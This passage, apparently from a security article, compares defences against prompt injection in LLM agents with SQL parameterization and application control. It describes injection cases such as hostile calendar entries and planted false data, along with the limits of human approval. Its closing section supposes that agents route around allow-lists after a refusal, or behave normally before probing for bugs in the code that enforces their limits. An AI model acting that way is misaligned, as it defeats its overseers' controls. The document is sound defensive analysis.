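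Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They propose six patterns for agents that do less:

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees the results | Any request the developers didn't foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of calls before reading data | Changing the plan after reading |
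| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads the data, and the planner handles only variables | Planning based on the text itself |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program first, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps nobody can know in advance |
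| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Details of the prompt that the answer might need |

A fixed plan stops injected text from adding a tool call, but the text can still change what a planned call contains. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, a hostile calendar entry can change the email's text but not its recipient. Planned calls can also be too powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an assistant restricted to searching for files and moving them could still move private files to a public place.

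"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" suggests the action selector for a customer-service chatbot, possibly with context minimization. A shop's chatbot built this way could send the customer a link to her last order, a link to the refund form, or a message that an employee will reply. It would be nearly immune to injected text but would do little more than a good menu.

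### False data and hasty approval

None of these designs can determine whether a statement is true. Someone can claim in an email that an undamaged kettle is broken, and a hotel can exaggerate on its website. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, such as when a seller writes text that persuades an agent to prefer one permitted product over another.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. The attacks succeeded 49.1 percent of the time without a defence and 25.0 percent with CaMeL's two models but not its data tracking. Normal tracking lowered this only to 23.1 percent, because CaMeL's code lost the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value. In strict mode, no attack succeeded. The lost labels were a fault in the code rather than the design, but the paper adds that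 complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark.

Several designs pass doubtful cases to a person. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6 percent of Progent's policy updates needed approval, few enough for someone to read properly. But a person asked to allow a refund on order K-1047 may not know whether the customer or an attacker supplied the order number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions, and that even careful ones can miss data hidden in an email draft as invisible characters.

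## How far does the comparison with HTML sanitizers hold?

The comparison holds well for an agent that writes shell commands, and less well for one that can only call a few functions with typed arguments. A developer can keep such functions simple, whereas a sanitizer must handle whatever browsers accept. But agents have two problems that sanitizers don't. No way of marking a sentence guarantees that a language model will treat it as data, and a model can try something else when an action is refused.

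### What carries over

A shell checker, like a sanitizer, examines text that a more complicated program will interpret later. According to *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025), cross-site scripting, SQL injection and shell injection all occur when a program passes untrusted text to a function that parses it, which lets whoever wrote the text control how the function interprets it. An agent's command line fits this description even though the model wrote it, because a stranger's email may have influenced the model.

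Permitted items can also do more than whoever wrote the list realised. A `data-help` attribute is harmless until a script on the page inserts its value as HTML, and `npm test` runs whatever the project's files define.

Later changes can make an old entry more dangerous. When the shop gave its refund tool an account argument, the unchanged allow-list entry began to permit payments to strangers. Website owners had the same problem whenever a site on their list uploaded a new library.

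### Application control

Allow-lists of programs have a similar weakness. Under application control, a computer runs only the software that its owner has approved. The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD, which is Australia's cyber agency, calls this one of the most effective ways to protect a system. Its guidance accepts three ways to identify an approved program:

- a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anybody alters the file
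- the publisher's digital certificate, together with the product's name
- the folder that contains the program, if the system prevents unauthorised changes there

ASD rejects rules based on file names because anybody can rename a file. A hash identifies a program much more reliably than a shell checker can predict what a command will do.

But identifying a program doesn't limit what it does once it runs. CERT NZ, New Zealand's computer emergency response team, warns that attackers can get around application control by using trusted software already on the list. Some of these programs compile and run code, so attackers can supply their own code as input to a program that has passed the check. Windows includes programs that attackers can misuse in such ways, and most setups approve them by default. ASD therefore recommends adding Microsoft's blocklist of them. This is a deny-list inside an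 allow-list, and somebody has to extend it whenever researchers find another such program.

ASD gives no figures for how many attacks application control prevents, so its high rating is expert judgement. The rating is plausible for office computers, because an attacker who would normally send a malicious program has to find a permitted one that can do the same job, which takes more skill. But a coding agent usually needs an interpreter for its ordinary work and is good at writing code for it, so a list of permitted programs will do little to limit the agent unless a sandbox also limits what those programs can access.

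Application control is one of the Essential Eight, a set of measures that ASD first published in 2017. *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*, from iTnews, reports that the agency is replacing them because it designed them before most organisations used cloud services. Chris Horlyck of ASD said AI agents might get their own chapter in the new series, partly because prompt injection differs so much from the threats that conventional controls address. The chapters ASD has published so far cover enterprise IT, operational technology and cloud services, and a separate overview covers AI.

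### Advantages that agents have

A shop that writes its own refund tool decides what the tool accepts, whereas sanitizer developers can't change HTML or the visitor's browser. The shop can require the amount to be a plain number and the order to be a label from a short table. The code that checks these values can pass them directly to the code that issues the refund, so no program has to parse them again. The shop loses this advantage if the tool's argument is a shell command or a database query, because it then has to deal with a language that somebody else designed.

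An agent's checker can also refuse a bad tool call, so it never needs to rewrite one. Most sanitizers delete the forbidden parts of a review and publish the rest, and Klein and Johns found thousands of fragments that were harmless until a sanitizer rewrote them. Kern describes three responses to a failed safety check: the program can stop completely, raise an exception that the surrounding server can catch before continuing with other requests, or return an error to the caller. Returning an error suits agents well because the model can use it to correct the call, whereas a customer who gets an error about a review's formatting may just give up.

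Refusals still have drawbacks. The strictest designs stopped agents from finishing many ordinary tasks, and explaining a refusal in detail may help an attacker improve the next attempt.

Agents are usually easier to monitor, too. An injected script runs in a visitor's browser, where the shop may never notice it, but most of an agent's calls go through the shop's own software. David C suggests logging tool calls and perhaps the model's full input and output. Failed calls are especially worth checking, because an attacker will probably need several attempts before an injection works.

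The shop can also delay or reverse some of its agent's actions:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|
| Save a draft reply | Yes |
| Change a customer's address | Yes, if the database keeps the old one |
| Issue a refund | Yes, while the payment is still waiting to go out |
| Send an email | No, but the shop could hold it for a few minutes first |

Delays help only if a person or a program looks for problems in the meantime. Once a customer's record has reached a stranger, the shop can't undo the disclosure.

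### Parameterized queries

Databases had a problem much like that of HTML, and programmers found a better solution. Suppose an employee at the shop searches for customers called O'Brien. A carelessly written program inserts the name into the text of a query in SQL, the language that most databases use:

```
SELECT email FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

Quotation marks show where the name starts and ends, so the database takes the apostrophe for the end of the name and tries to interpret `Brien'` as part of the command. This search just fails, but an attacker could choose the text after the apostrophe so that the query did something else. A parameterized query, which programmers also call a prepared statement, keeps the name separate:

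```
Query:   SELECT email FROM customers WHERE surname = ?
Value:   O'Brien
```

The database parses a parameterized query with only a placeholder where the value will go, which fixes the query's structure. It then uses the value wherever the placeholder appears and never parses it as SQL. This requires no list of dangerous characters and no separate checker that could parse the value differently from the database.

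The results have been very good where programmers had to use this method. In 2013 Google began changing the functions its programmers use to query its main databases so that they accept only a special type instead of ordinary text. Programmers can create this type only in a few safe ways, and a program that supplies anything else won't compile. In 2024 Google reported that it had seen no SQL injection vulnerabilities in hundreds of applications over the previous decade. It used similar methods against cross-site scripting, and hundreds of complex web applications built on its hardened frameworks together averaged less than one report of it a year.

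These are the company's own figures, and few organisations have as much control over their programmers' tools. Kern (2024) explains in *Secure by Design at Google* why advice alone was not enough. The rule has to hold for every query in the program, but in a large project somebody eventually forgets it and a reviewer misses the mistake.

Many programmers elsewhere still build queries by joining pieces of text. Momeni, Laverghetta and colleagues, in *Measuring the Absolute and Relative Prevalence of SQL Concatenations and SQL-Identifier Injections*, examined 4.8 million files from public GitHub projects. They found at least one such query in 42 percent of the Java files, 56 percent of the C# files and 91 percent of the PHP files. Joining text is safe if all the pieces come from the programmer, so these figures don't show how many of the files were vulnerable.

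Sometimes programmers have no choice, because a placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column. Momeni and colleagues surveyed ten implementations of prepared statements, and none supported names. If the shop lets customers sort products by price or brand, its program has to put the column's name into the query some other way. At least 300 (8 percent) of the 3,757 SQL injection reports that the researchers classified from 2022 and 2023 involved such names.

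A small allow-list solves this problem. The program compares the customer's choice with `price` and `brand` and inserts its own copy of the matching name. The list is reliable because each entry is a complete value with one known effect.

David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites. That seems too optimistic for software in general, because MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* ranks SQL injection second, up from third the year before, with cross-site scripting still first. Missing authorization, which rose from ninth to fourth, is the same kind of gap that Mellafe Zuvic found in the default settings of agent frameworks.

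### Why prompt injection may be worse

David C thinks the comparison between SQL injection and prompt injection is dangerous because it suggests that somebody will find an equivalent of parameterized queries. Parameterized queries enforce a distinction that databases already make between commands and values, but language models don't make that distinction. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could have repaired its compiler by giving it separate references for the two files, but no similar repair exists for a model, so developers can only make attacks less likely or less harmful. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

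Agents are also harder than web pages to protect through encoding. The two sanitizers that survived Klein and Johns's test did so because they consistently encoded special characters, which makes a browser display them as text. No encoding makes an agent treat the sentence "Please send the refund to my new account" as data, and no grammar determines whether the sentence is data or an instruction. An agent that summarises complaints should only report it, while one that handles refunds should consider it as a request.

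Models have become much better at resisting injections since David C wrote in December 2025. That fits the argument that successful attacks can become rarer but can't be ruled out.

Developers can still set the structure of the system around the model. David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model and cites the paper that introduced CaMeL, which writes a program before either of its models reads any untrusted text. The program is like a parameterized SQL query, and the variables that hold information from an email are like the values supplied to the query. A stranger's email can't add a tool call to the program, just as a customer's surname can't add a command to the query.

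CaMeL's protection is weaker than a database's because its quarantined model has to interpret the email, and the email's text can cause it to produce a wrong output. A database only compares `O'Brien` with the surnames in a table.

The support agent's task resembles the column-name problem, because a customer's email has to select part of the structure as well as supply a value. Giving the model a short list of fixed jobs to choose from serves the same purpose as the list of `price` and `brand`.

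Parameterized queries became popular partly because they barely limited what programmers could do. Fixing an agent's plan in advance can make the agent much less useful, as CaMeL's results on Slack tasks showed. Companies may therefore be slow to adopt such designs even if they work. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the history of SQL injection, which led to a decade of breaches before defaults improved.

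### Agents that try again

A piece of HTML stays the same after a customer submits it, although the customer can write another. An agent routinely reads error messages and chooses a different approach. Changing approach is often useful, for example when a tool is temporarily unavailable, but it also means that an agent can find gaps in an allow-list without anybody attacking it, as some did in Yang and colleagues' tests when a narrower tool failed.

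The difference matters most if an agent is trying to get around its limits. Research on sanitizers offers little guidance here, because the attackers were always outsiders who could only send text. An agent already has legitimate access, and it could behave normally for a long time before trying to bypass its limits.

A sandbox or a missing reference still works against such an agent, unless the agent finds a bug in the software that enforces the limit. This is a real possibility because current models are very good at finding bugs. The shop can give its agent fewer opportunities to look for one by ending the session after a few refused calls and having an employee read the log, though this will also end some sessions in which the agent only made honest mistakes.
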